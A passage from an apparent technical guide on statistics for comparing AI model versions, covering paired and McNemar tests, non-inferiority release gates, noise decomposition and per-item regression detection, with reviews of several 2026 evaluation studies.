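| Tool replies | yes, for the same call in the same state | yes, for the same call in the same state | only for recorded calls | only for recorded calls |
| Clock and network | yes, if the sandbox controls both | partly; the model's response time varies | no | no |
| Simulated user | yes, while the conversations match | yes, while the conversations match | yes, while the conversations match | yes, while the conversations match |

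## Statistical tests for paired results

Once both versions have run on the same items, the evaluator has to decide whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Suppose the baseline passes 800 of 1,000 items and the candidate passes 820, with 60 items improving and 40 regressing.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 760 | 40 | 800 |
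| Baseline fails | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

If the items are independent and each version ran once on each item, a common test is to divide the difference in accuracy by its standard error. The result is called z. If the versions were equally good, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

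Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or 1.75 percentage points. The 2-point difference then has a z of 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.25, which is consistent with noise. For the same 2,000 runs, the variance formula for flips, which accounts for the pairing, gives a standard error of √((0.04 + 0.06 − 0.02²)/1,000), or 1.00 point. This raises z to 2.0, which is borderline evidence of an improvement.

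### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the 100 items on which the versions disagree. If the two versions are equally good, each of these items is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The usual form of the test is

z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

which here is 20/10 = 2.0, with a p-value of 0.046. The exact form calculates the chance that 100 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, which is 0.057. One p-value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and the other is above it.

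The two p-values differ because the number of losses must be a whole number, whereas the normal curve behind z is smooth. The probability of exactly 40 losses is about 1.1%. The exact test includes all of it, but the area under the curve beyond 40 includes only about half. The curve also leaves out about half the probability of exactly 60 losses, so the exact p-value is about 1.1 percentage points higher.

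With 100 disagreements, the exact test at the 5% level requires a split of at least 61 to 39. A split that uneven happens by chance only 3.5% of the time, so the test is stricter than its nominal 5%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports the false-positive rates of several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0%. The ordinary z version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%. The paper recommends the mid-p test as a compromise. This test counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail, and its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the running example, it gives a p-value of 0.046.

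Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact test and the continuity-corrected z test that approximates it. The software library *evalci*, which is used to compare language models, offers these two versions (Chandrahas, 2026). A stricter test is reasonable when wrongly approving an upgrade would do serious harm, but the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results. In any case, p-values of 0.046 and 0.057 represent almost the same strength of evidence.

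McNemar's test only checks whether gains and losses balance. If 200 of 1,000 items improved and 200 regressed, z would be 0 and the p-value 1, even though a fifth of the items got worse. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing medical AI agents, points out that opposite effects can cancel in this test, while a simple count of flips ignores their direction. Evaluators should therefore report the number of gains and the number of losses alongside the p-value.

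Chance alone can also produce equal gains and losses, as it did for the unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.7, so the evaluator needs to run each item repeatedly to distinguish chance from real changes.

### A limit on the rate of regressions

A company that wants to limit regressions needs a test based on losses alone, such as an exact binomial upper bound on the loss rate. For 40 losses in 1,000 pairs, the bound is 5.2%, the loss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing 40 or fewer losses. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives the formula and its guarantee that, for any sample size, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

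If the company's limit is 5%, the candidate in the example does not meet it. Only 4% of the pairs were losses, but the upper bound is above 5%. To meet the limit, the candidate could have had at most 38 losses. With 200 gains and 200 losses, the upper bound would be 22%, so this test would detect the problem that McNemar's test misses.

When there are no losses, the bound is easy to calculate by hand. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of seeing no losses in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An evaluator who sees no losses in 100 pairs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 pairs without a loss, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) notes that the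 ordinary normal interval treats a count of zero as having no uncertainty, which makes it useless here.

The company also has to choose the denominator for the loss rate. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model replacement that raised the score on 100 items from 75 to 79, with seven gains and three losses. The loss rate was 3% of all items, or 4% of those the old model got right. In the running example, the two rates are 4% and 5%.

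The bound covers all losses, including those due to chance. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on coding agents in which the median share of tasks that changed between pass and fail was 13% when the same agent ran again. If about half of those changes were losses, even an unchanged agent would exceed a 5% limit. Running the baseline twice shows how many losses to expect without an upgrade.

A test can set separate requirements for gains and losses. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving the instructions given to AI graders, accepts an edit only if a lower bound on the repair rate is high enough and an upper bound on the regression rate is low enough.

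### Failing to find harm

A company may instead set a limit on how far the average score can fall, either overall or for each group of tasks. It should then approve a candidate only if a non-inferiority test provides evidence that any decline is within that limit. Finding no significant decline is not enough, because a small or noisy test rarely detects one.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two approval rules in a simulation. The candidate model improved on 31 groups of tasks, but its average score on one other group fell by 0.022, just past the limit of 0.020. With 512 items per group, a rule that approved the candidate unless the harm was statistically significant approved it in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority rule approved it in 2.6%.

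The first rule did so badly partly because it corrected for the number of groups. Checking 32 groups creates many chances for a false alarm, so the correction requires stronger evidence of harm in each group, which makes a harmful candidate more likely to be approved. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need this correction because it approves a candidate only if every group passes, and a candidate that is too harmful in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group.

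The stricter rule needs a lot of data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public digits dataset, it kept the old model in every run because there was too little evidence to approve a new one.

### Paired and clustered standard errors

McNemar's test works only for pass-or-fail results. For graded scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference d on each item and using the standard error of those differences:

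SE(paired) = √( Σ(d − average d)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The 95% confidence interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the running example, it goes from just above 0 to just below 4 points.

Miller also asks authors to publish the correlation r between two models' scores. A reader can then apply the variance formula to the separate standard errors:

SE(paired)² = SE(B)² + SE(C)² − 2r × SE(B) × SE(C)

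In the example, the correlation r is 0.68. When both models' scores have equal variance and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. A worked example in Miller's November 2024 paper gets this wrong. Each model's scores in that example have a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the difference is 1/6 without pairing and should be 1/12 with it. The paper gives 1/9, which is a reduction of only a third and does not follow from its own formula.

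The slip also affects a later calculation, although the formulas are correct. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Replacing 1/9 with 1/12 lowers the estimate to about 727.

All these calculations assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about the same passage. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

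SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups (Σ within group (d − average d))² )

Suppose the 1,000 items in the example were 100 customer accounts with ten questions each, and that the questions about an account always changed together. The 60 gains would then come from six accounts and the 40 losses from four. The standard error would rise from 1.0 to 3.2 points, and z would fall from 2.0 to 0.6, because six accounts improving and four getting worse is only weak evidence of a real difference.

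The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error for a single model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

### The sign-flip test

A permutation test does not rely on the normal curve. If the two versions are interchangeable, swapping their labels on any item flips the sign of that item's difference and gives an equally likely result. The evaluator flips the signs in every possible combination and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With many items, a large random sample of combinations is enough.

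For pass-or-fail results, pairs that agree have a difference of zero, which flipping the sign doesn't change, so only the 100 disagreements affect the sign-flip test. The test makes each disagreement a gain or a loss with equal probability and gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test, 0.057. Unlike the McNemar test, it also works for graded scores and related items.

When items are related, the evaluator flips the signs of the score differences for a whole group together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that set up software, does this with 14 families of tasks, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. Of these, 24 produced a difference as large as the one between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the p-value was 0.0015. Between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the p-value was 0.59. This approach suits a small number of groups better than the clustered standard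 error, which relies on having many groups.

With very few pairs, the test can't reach significance. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the smallest possible two-sided p-value with F independent differences is 2/2^F. With five seeds, the p-value therefore can't fall below 0.0625, however large the improvement, and an evaluator needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05.

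*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) states that the test also assumes the differences are symmetric around zero, which is a stronger condition than an average difference of zero. Suppose a candidate gains one point on nine items in ten and loses nine points on the tenth. Its average change is zero, but a small sample can easily miss such rare, severe regressions. A sample of eight items has a 43% chance of containing only gains, which would give a p-value of 0.008.

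### Question noise and answer noise

A comparison can come out differently on another occasion because the benchmark contains different questions or because the models give different answers to the same ones. Wang separates these two sources of noise:

Var(C − B) = variance of the expected difference between questions + average variance of the difference within a question

The first part is question noise. It is large if the candidate is much better on some questions and much worse on others. The second is answer noise, which comes from sampling. With n questions and K runs of each version per question, the variance of the average difference is

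(Q + A/K) / n

where Q is the question noise and A the answer noise for a single run of each version. Repeating runs reduces only the answer noise, while adding questions reduces both.

Wang's rough figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much pairing and averaging can help. The table gives these figures for models that solve about half the problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
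|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the noise from questions that are easy or hard for both models, and averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from randomness in the answers, so a comparison needs both to reduce both sources of noise.

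Wang found a larger benefit on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, when comparing two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the paired comparison gave a z of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) raised z to 3.5. The standard error from questions was about a sixth of the standard error from answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the ratio was typically less than half, even between different finished models.

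These results show that repeated runs can be very useful on a fixed benchmark. On MATH500, unlimited repetition would typically cut the variance to a fifth or less, a reduction that would otherwise require at least five times as many questions. But if new questions take no extra effort to obtain, adding them is better than repeating old ones, because for a fixed total number of runs, the formula gives the lowest variance when each question is run once (K = 1).

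In practice, writing and checking a good question costs money. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of repeats:

K = √( (A/Q) × (cost of a new question / cost of a run) )

In a paired comparison, one run means running each version once. If a new question costs 25 times as much as one such run, the noise ratios suggest at least ten repeats per question on MATH500 and about 30 on SWE-bench.

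Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from repetition. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems and estimated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five.

The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues scored one model at a time, which makes question difficulty a major source of noise. Most of that noise cancels out in a paired comparison. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes answers more consistent. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger than answer noise at a temperature of 0.2 but smaller at 0.8.

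An evaluator can measure both kinds of noise in a pilot with two or three runs per question. The average within-question variance gives the answer noise, A. With K runs per question, the variance of the averaged differences still contains A/K of answer noise, so the evaluator has to subtract that to get Q. Skipping the subtraction causes a large error when Q is small. In Wang's check on MATH500, with five runs per question, skipping it produced errors of about 70% that did not go away with more questions.

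When item-level results are unavailable, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's accuracy. In the running example, this gives about 1.2 points, compared with the actual 1.0.

Averaging has its own drawbacks. If a candidate succeeds 61% of the time on every question and the baseline succeeds 60% of the time, the difference will be statistically significant with enough runs, even if nobody would notice it. A higher average can also hide a serious loss. In one of Wang's examples, a model succeeds 10% of the time on every question, and another always succeeds on half the questions and never on the rest. The second averages 50%, but someone who can check answers and keep trying would eventually solve every question with the first and only half with the second.

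### Comparing more than two models

Each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the rate to 4%.

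Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one test of whether any of the models differ, based on the model

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + remaining noise

The question effect is the same for every model, so it plays the role that pairing plays with two. With exactly two models, the test gives the same result as Miller's paired comparison. When questions come in groups, a mixed model adds a random effect for each group. (It is "mixed" because it treats the models as fixed and the questions and groups as random draws.)

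The paper applies these methods to six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. The overall test showed clear differences between the models, with a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when answers were not matched by question. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three afterwards. Two of those three differences were also significant in the mixed model, and the third narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034.

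Mixed models are easy to misspecify. Mandujano Reyes first included an effect for each subject but not for each question, and got a standard error of about 1.6 points, close to the unpaired value. Every model answers questions in every subject, so a subject effect does little to pair the answers. Adding the question effect reduced the standard error to 1.3 points, in line with the paired tests.

These calculations are approximate for pass-or-fail scores. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several models, then compares individual pairs of models with exact McNemar tests.

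A company choosing an upgrade may not need to compare every pair of systems. Comparing five candidates only with the baseline takes five tests instead of 15, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.0033. The company still has to count every candidate it tested, including those it rejected. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same test data. The search approved a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials without correction and in 3% with it.

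### Items, users and seeds

The right unit of analysis depends on what the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.

| Conclusion about | Independent unit | What not to count as independent |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | An item, or a group of related items | Repeated runs of one item |
| New users | A user | Several requests from one user |
| New training runs | A training seed | Many items tested on one trained model |
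| The same fixed tasks, run again | A run of an item, compared within that item | Runs that share the same random draws |

Suppose the evaluator in the running example repeats all 1,000 items ten times and every result comes out the same. There are now 600 gains and 400 losses in 10,000 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a z of 6.3, but the correct z is still 2.0 because the repeats provide no information about any new task.

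Repeated runs of the same item are not perfectly correlated, so they add some information. If ρ is the correlation between these runs, pooling R runs per item as if they were independent makes a confidence interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ). In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median ρ was 0.74, so this factor is about 2 with five runs. They also found that this pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems, because differences in difficulty between problems add no uncertainty when the same problems will be used next time.

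The simplest way to handle repeats is to average them before testing. To draw conclusions about new household tasks from Fan and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator would average the 48 differences for each task and use those averages in the paired standard error or the sign-flip test. The same method works when each user makes many requests.

Seeds need more care because some affect many items at once. A separate sampling seed for each answer adds independent noise to each item. A training seed, as Wang notes, changes the model itself and so affects all its answers together. Testing one pair of trained models on 1,000 items can show which of those two models is better, but it provides only one comparison between the training methods. Sharma's 22 seeds gave 22 independent differences for each government goal. Similarly, when a simulated outage affects a whole batch of tasks, the batch is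 the unit of analysis.

The same limit applies to the 3/n rule. If an evaluator runs 100 items ten times each and sees no regressions, n is 100 for conclusions about new items. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such items would show a regression in ten paired runs. Counting all 1,000 pairs would instead give a bound of 0.3%.

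## Telling a real regression on one item from a chance failure

A test on the average can show that the candidate is better overall, but not which items got worse. To find those, an evaluator has to judge each item separately, with much less data for each judgement.

### The negative flip rate

In 2020, Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate, which measures regression on individual items as the share of all items that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong.

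The negative flip rate can be high even when accuracy doesn't change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%, so replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. In another experiment, they trained the new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one got right. This reduced the rate from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no change in accuracy.

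In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to language models. They updated a base model, retrained it for the same task and counted the answers that went from right to wrong. An extra training step reduced these flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

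Yan and colleagues' classifiers always give the same label to the same image. The multiple-choice tests in MUSCLE are also deterministic, because they take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A flip in either case therefore reflects a difference between the two models.

The negative flip rate, the share of items that the old version passes and the new version fails, becomes misleading when models sample their answers. If both versions pass every item with probability 0.7, independent single runs give an expected negative flip rate of 21%, even though no item has regressed. If both versions always pass the same 70% of items and always fail the rest, the rate is zero. Expected accuracy is 70% in both cases.

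A count of flips also doesn't show which ones are real regressions. An item whose pass probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 shows a negative flip in 32% of single comparisons, compared with 16% if it had stayed at 0.8.

### Testing each item with repeated runs

To tell a real regression from a chance failure, evaluators can run each item K times with each version and compare the two pass rates. Suppose the baseline passes 40 of 50 runs and the candidate passes 30 of 50. Fisher's exact test holds the totals of 70 passes and 30 failures fixed and computes the probability that a random division into two groups of 50 would be at least this uneven. This probability, the p-value, is 0.049. With the same pass rates but ten runs per version (8 passes against 6), the p-value is 0.63.

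McNemar's test doesn't apply here because separately sampled runs have no natural pairs. If the two versions share their sampling noise, their runs form pairs, and a paired test may need fewer runs.

The evaluator also has to correct for the number of items, since a 5% threshold could flag about 50 of 1,000 unchanged ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged items that have not really changed. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

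p-value at rank r ≤ 0.05 × r / number of items

It then flags the first r items. For example, it flags 100 of 1,000 items if the hundredth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005. Even if all 1,000 items were unchanged, only about five would have p-values that low, which is 5% of the 100 flagged.

The last step is to require a minimum change, such as 20 percentage points, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. *AgentAssay* requires both significance and a minimum change before it reports a regression. If a test finds no significant change but had too few runs to detect one reliably, the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "pass".

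### How many runs are enough

The table shows roughly how often Fisher's test detects a fall in one item's pass probability. The stricter threshold, 0.01, is about what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applies when it flags a fifth of the items.

| Fall in pass probability | Runs per version | Detected at p < 0.05 | Detected at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
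| 0.9 to 0.5 | 10 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 50 | 99% | 95% |

Ten runs therefore miss most regressions on single items, even large ones. Fifty runs find most large regressions but still miss many moderate ones.

*AgentAssay* gives a formula for the number of runs needed per version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the old and new pass probabilities, z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ depends on the desired chance of detection. To detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 with 80% probability, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 62 runs per version. At the stricter threshold in the table, the test needs about 117 runs per version. *AgentAssay* estimates that a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, so testing one item with 62 runs per version would cost $620 to $1,860.

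If the true fall is exactly the minimum change, the measured fall will be below the minimum about half the time, however many runs there are. To catch falls of 20 points reliably, an evaluator should therefore set the minimum lower, perhaps at 10 points, and do enough runs to detect them.

### Regressions across three GPT versions

Xu and Wu used this method on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 50 runs per question and a minimum change of 20 points. They took 900 questions from three benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following precise instructions). The requests were identical except for the model's name.

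The table gives the results after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
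| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

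On every benchmark, each upgrade made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. Some changes cancelled out over two upgrades. On Omni-MATH, results changed reliably on 23% of questions in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between the original model, GPT-5.4, and the final one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

"Practically equivalent" means that the 95% confidence interval for the change lies between −20 and +20 points, so a question in that column may still have lost 10 points. Lowering the minimum change from 20 to 10 points added at most two percentage points to the share of reliable changes on any benchmark, because small changes are rarely significant with 50 runs. At a significance threshold of 0.01, the pass rate has to change by about 16 points if one version always passes, and by up to 28 points if the question is moderately difficult.

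The scoring rule also affected the results. IFBench can score answers strictly or loosely, and loose scoring ignores certain formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict average fell by 3.9 points, but the loose average fell by only 0.04. The share of answers that passed only loose scoring rose from 5.1% to 9.0%. A human reader might not notice a small formatting error, but it can make an answer unusable if another program reads the output. The table uses strict scoring, so some of the 13.3% of prompts that got worse may have got worse only in formatting.

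### Checking Xu and Wu's results

To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each question, randomly assigned 50 to each version, and reran the whole analysis on the shuffled results. They did this 1,000 times for each benchmark and upgrade. In at least 95% of these shuffles, the method flagged no questions. This is strong evidence that sampling noise alone did not produce the hundreds of changes in the real data.

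The shuffles don't prove that every flagged prompt really changed. Shuffling removes all real changes at once, which makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure very strict. With 300 IFBench prompts and no real changes, the first prompt to be flagged typically needs a p-value below about 0.0002. In the real comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, about 65 prompts were flagged, so the threshold rose to about 0.011, which an unchanged prompt could pass much more easily.

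The procedure allows 5% of flagged questions to be false positives on average, which would be about 23 of the 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons. The actual number is probably lower because Fisher's test is stricter than its nominal level.

The measured size of a flagged change also tends to be too large. If a pass probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the test at the 0.01 threshold usually flags it only when the measured fall is at least 26 points. Rerunning both versions on the flagged items gives a less biased estimate and removes many false alarms. It also takes far fewer runs than adding runs to every item.

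The order of the runs is a more serious weakness. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, Xu and Wu ran all the GPT-5.4 requests, then GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, randomising the order of questions only within each model's runs. A hosted model's answers can change from one day to the next, as Suzuki found, and such a change would look like a difference between versions. Shuffling the labels can't separate the two causes, because it tests only whether the two sets of results differ. Running GPT-5.4 again at the end would have shown whether its results had changed.

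The percentages also depend on the benchmarks. Xu and Wu tested 30 questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks and counted those that at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time. In each category, they chose the benchmark with the highest share of such questions. Omni-MATH had 70%, while the widely used MMLU-Pro had 7%. This is a sensible way to find questions where changes can show up, and they kept the screening data out of the main results. But a company whose tasks almost always succeed should expect a smaller share of regressions.

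### Two earlier studies of repeated runs

Xu and Wu's study extends work by Cacioli, who ran small open models ten times on each of 2,000 exam questions. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with performance reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested.

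Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single run of each model at temperature 0. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). They showed changes on 329 questions, but the repeated runs classed 83 of those (25%) as unchanged. Those 83 were only about 5% of all unchanged questions. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that single runs falsely flagged 25% of unchanged questions.

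The 42% depends on a lenient definition of a reliable change. Cacioli divided each change by one typical error for the pair of models, and that error was small because most of the questions were ones that a model always or never got right. By the stated cutoffs, a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. An unchanged question with a pass probability of 0.5 shows a difference that large about half the time.

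Cacioli's shuffling check does not show how many of the changes are real. Its limits, 229 for the Llama pair and 299 for the Qwen pair, are what we would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 426 and 560 flagged changes. If the check worked that way, it tested whether improvements outnumbered regressions, not whether the changes exceeded the noise. In that case, the fact that Qwen's 254 regressions fell below the limit is not evidence that they were noise. The typical flagged Qwen question changed by nine answers in ten, far more than sampling noise would produce.

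Another pattern in the Llama results is partly due to chance. Among the questions analysed, 163 of those the old model passed at most 20% of the time improved and none got worse, while 105 of those it passed at least 80% of the time got worse and none improved. Some of the old model's high scores were lucky, so they would have fallen in a new set of runs even without an upgrade. A team that builds a regression suite from items the baseline passed ten times out of ten has the same problem, since an item with a pass probability of 0.8 will pass all ten runs 11% of the time. The team should run the baseline again on the chosen items before comparing it with a candidate.

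The other study, *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, tests agents on longer tasks. This July 2026 blog post from Toloka, an AI evaluation company, compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 simulated office workflows. An agent had to read records and policies, use tools and leave a database in exactly the right state. Each model ran every workflow five times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. Sol scored 3.7 and 4.0 points lower than GPT-5.5 at the two effort levels, and Terra scored 8.7 and 6.7 points lower. All four differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

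Five runs are too few for a strict test on each workflow, so Toloka looked for strong flips, where one version passed at least four runs and the other at most one. It found 123 strong regressions and 30 strong improvements across the four comparisons. An unchanged workflow with a pass probability of 0.5 has a 3.5% chance of showing a strong regression and an equal chance of showing a strong improvement. Chance alone therefore can't explain the imbalance, but it could account for up to about 30 of the regressions.

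The way the runs failed also helps tell a real regression from a chance failure. Toloka had an AI model review every strong flip twice. In about a third of the regressions, the agent did too much, for example by creating a duplicate ticket. In about a quarter, it wrote a wrong value. One agent correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697. The reviews also found 22 regressions in which the simulated user behaved differently with the two versions. In 21 of these, the agent failed in the same way in at least four of its five runs, so a single unlucky conversation was not the cause.

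Repeated runs do not reveal faults in the grading. Toloka found five tasks with suspected grading errors, including three in which correct notifications could fail because they were in a different order. Such a fault can make a harmless change look like a regression that appears on every run. Removing all five tasks changed the main results by at most 0.11 points. Toloka also tested GPT-5.5 in April and May but GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that a hidden change in the provider's service could have contributed to the difference in results.

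### Judging groups of similar items

Grouping similar items gives an evaluator more data for each judgement. Suppose the pass rate on each of ten items falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and each version is run ten times on every item. Testing the items separately at the 5% level detects each fall 6% of the time, but testing the group's average detects the overall fall about 88% of the time.

Grouping works poorly when only one item gets worse. If one item falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the other nine stay at 0.8, the group's average falls by only 0.04. The group test detects this about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a test on the affected item alone.

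*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks automatically using the logs of a coding agent. It divided 500 software tasks into groups of 5 to 19 in which the agent had behaved similarly and had mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change to the model or its instructions, the method runs one to four tasks from each group and predicts which groups have got worse, so that a developer can test those first.

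The table shows the four changes they studied.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

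Muse and colleagues compared their ranking with a random order, using a score that is higher when the regressed groups are found earlier. Their ranking scored 8% to 49% higher, depending on the change and on how many tasks the method ran from each group.

However, they counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, without a significance test. Suppose ten tasks all succeeded with the old version and each has a 95% chance of success with either version. There is a 40% chance that at least one fails with the new version and the group counts as a regression. The grouping makes this more likely, because a group in which every task succeeded can only stay the same or get worse. The tasks used for the prediction also belong to the group being judged, so running four tasks from a group of five reveals most of the answer in advance. The method may still be useful for deciding what to test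 first, but these results don't show how well it finds real regressions.

### Release gates for groups

The non-inferiority rule that Zhang and colleagues simulated is a release gate, used to decide whether a candidate may replace the baseline. The team testing the candidate fixes the groups and the permitted declines in advance. If any group fails, the old version stays in use, and the team can't adjust the candidate and try again on the same data.

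The gate was tested on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It treated each of the ten digits as a group and permitted a decline of three points. Each candidate blended the old network's weights with the weights of a copy that had trained for longer. In the first experiment, the copy trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and its overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%, while the blends scored about 94.9%. In the second, the copy trained on all ten digits and reached 95.9%, while the blends scored between 95.4% and 95.7%. In both experiments, every blend submitted to the gate failed.

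The gate had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. It subtracts a safety margin from the measured change in accuracy and requires the result to be no lower than −0.03. For pass-or-fail scores and a 5% error rate, the margin is

2 × √(ln 20 / (2n))

where n is the number of images. With 36 images, this is about 0.41, so a candidate would need a measured gain of 38 points on every digit to pass. The old network was already right about 95% of the time, so even a perfect candidate would have failed. A candidate with no measured change would need about 6,700 images per digit.

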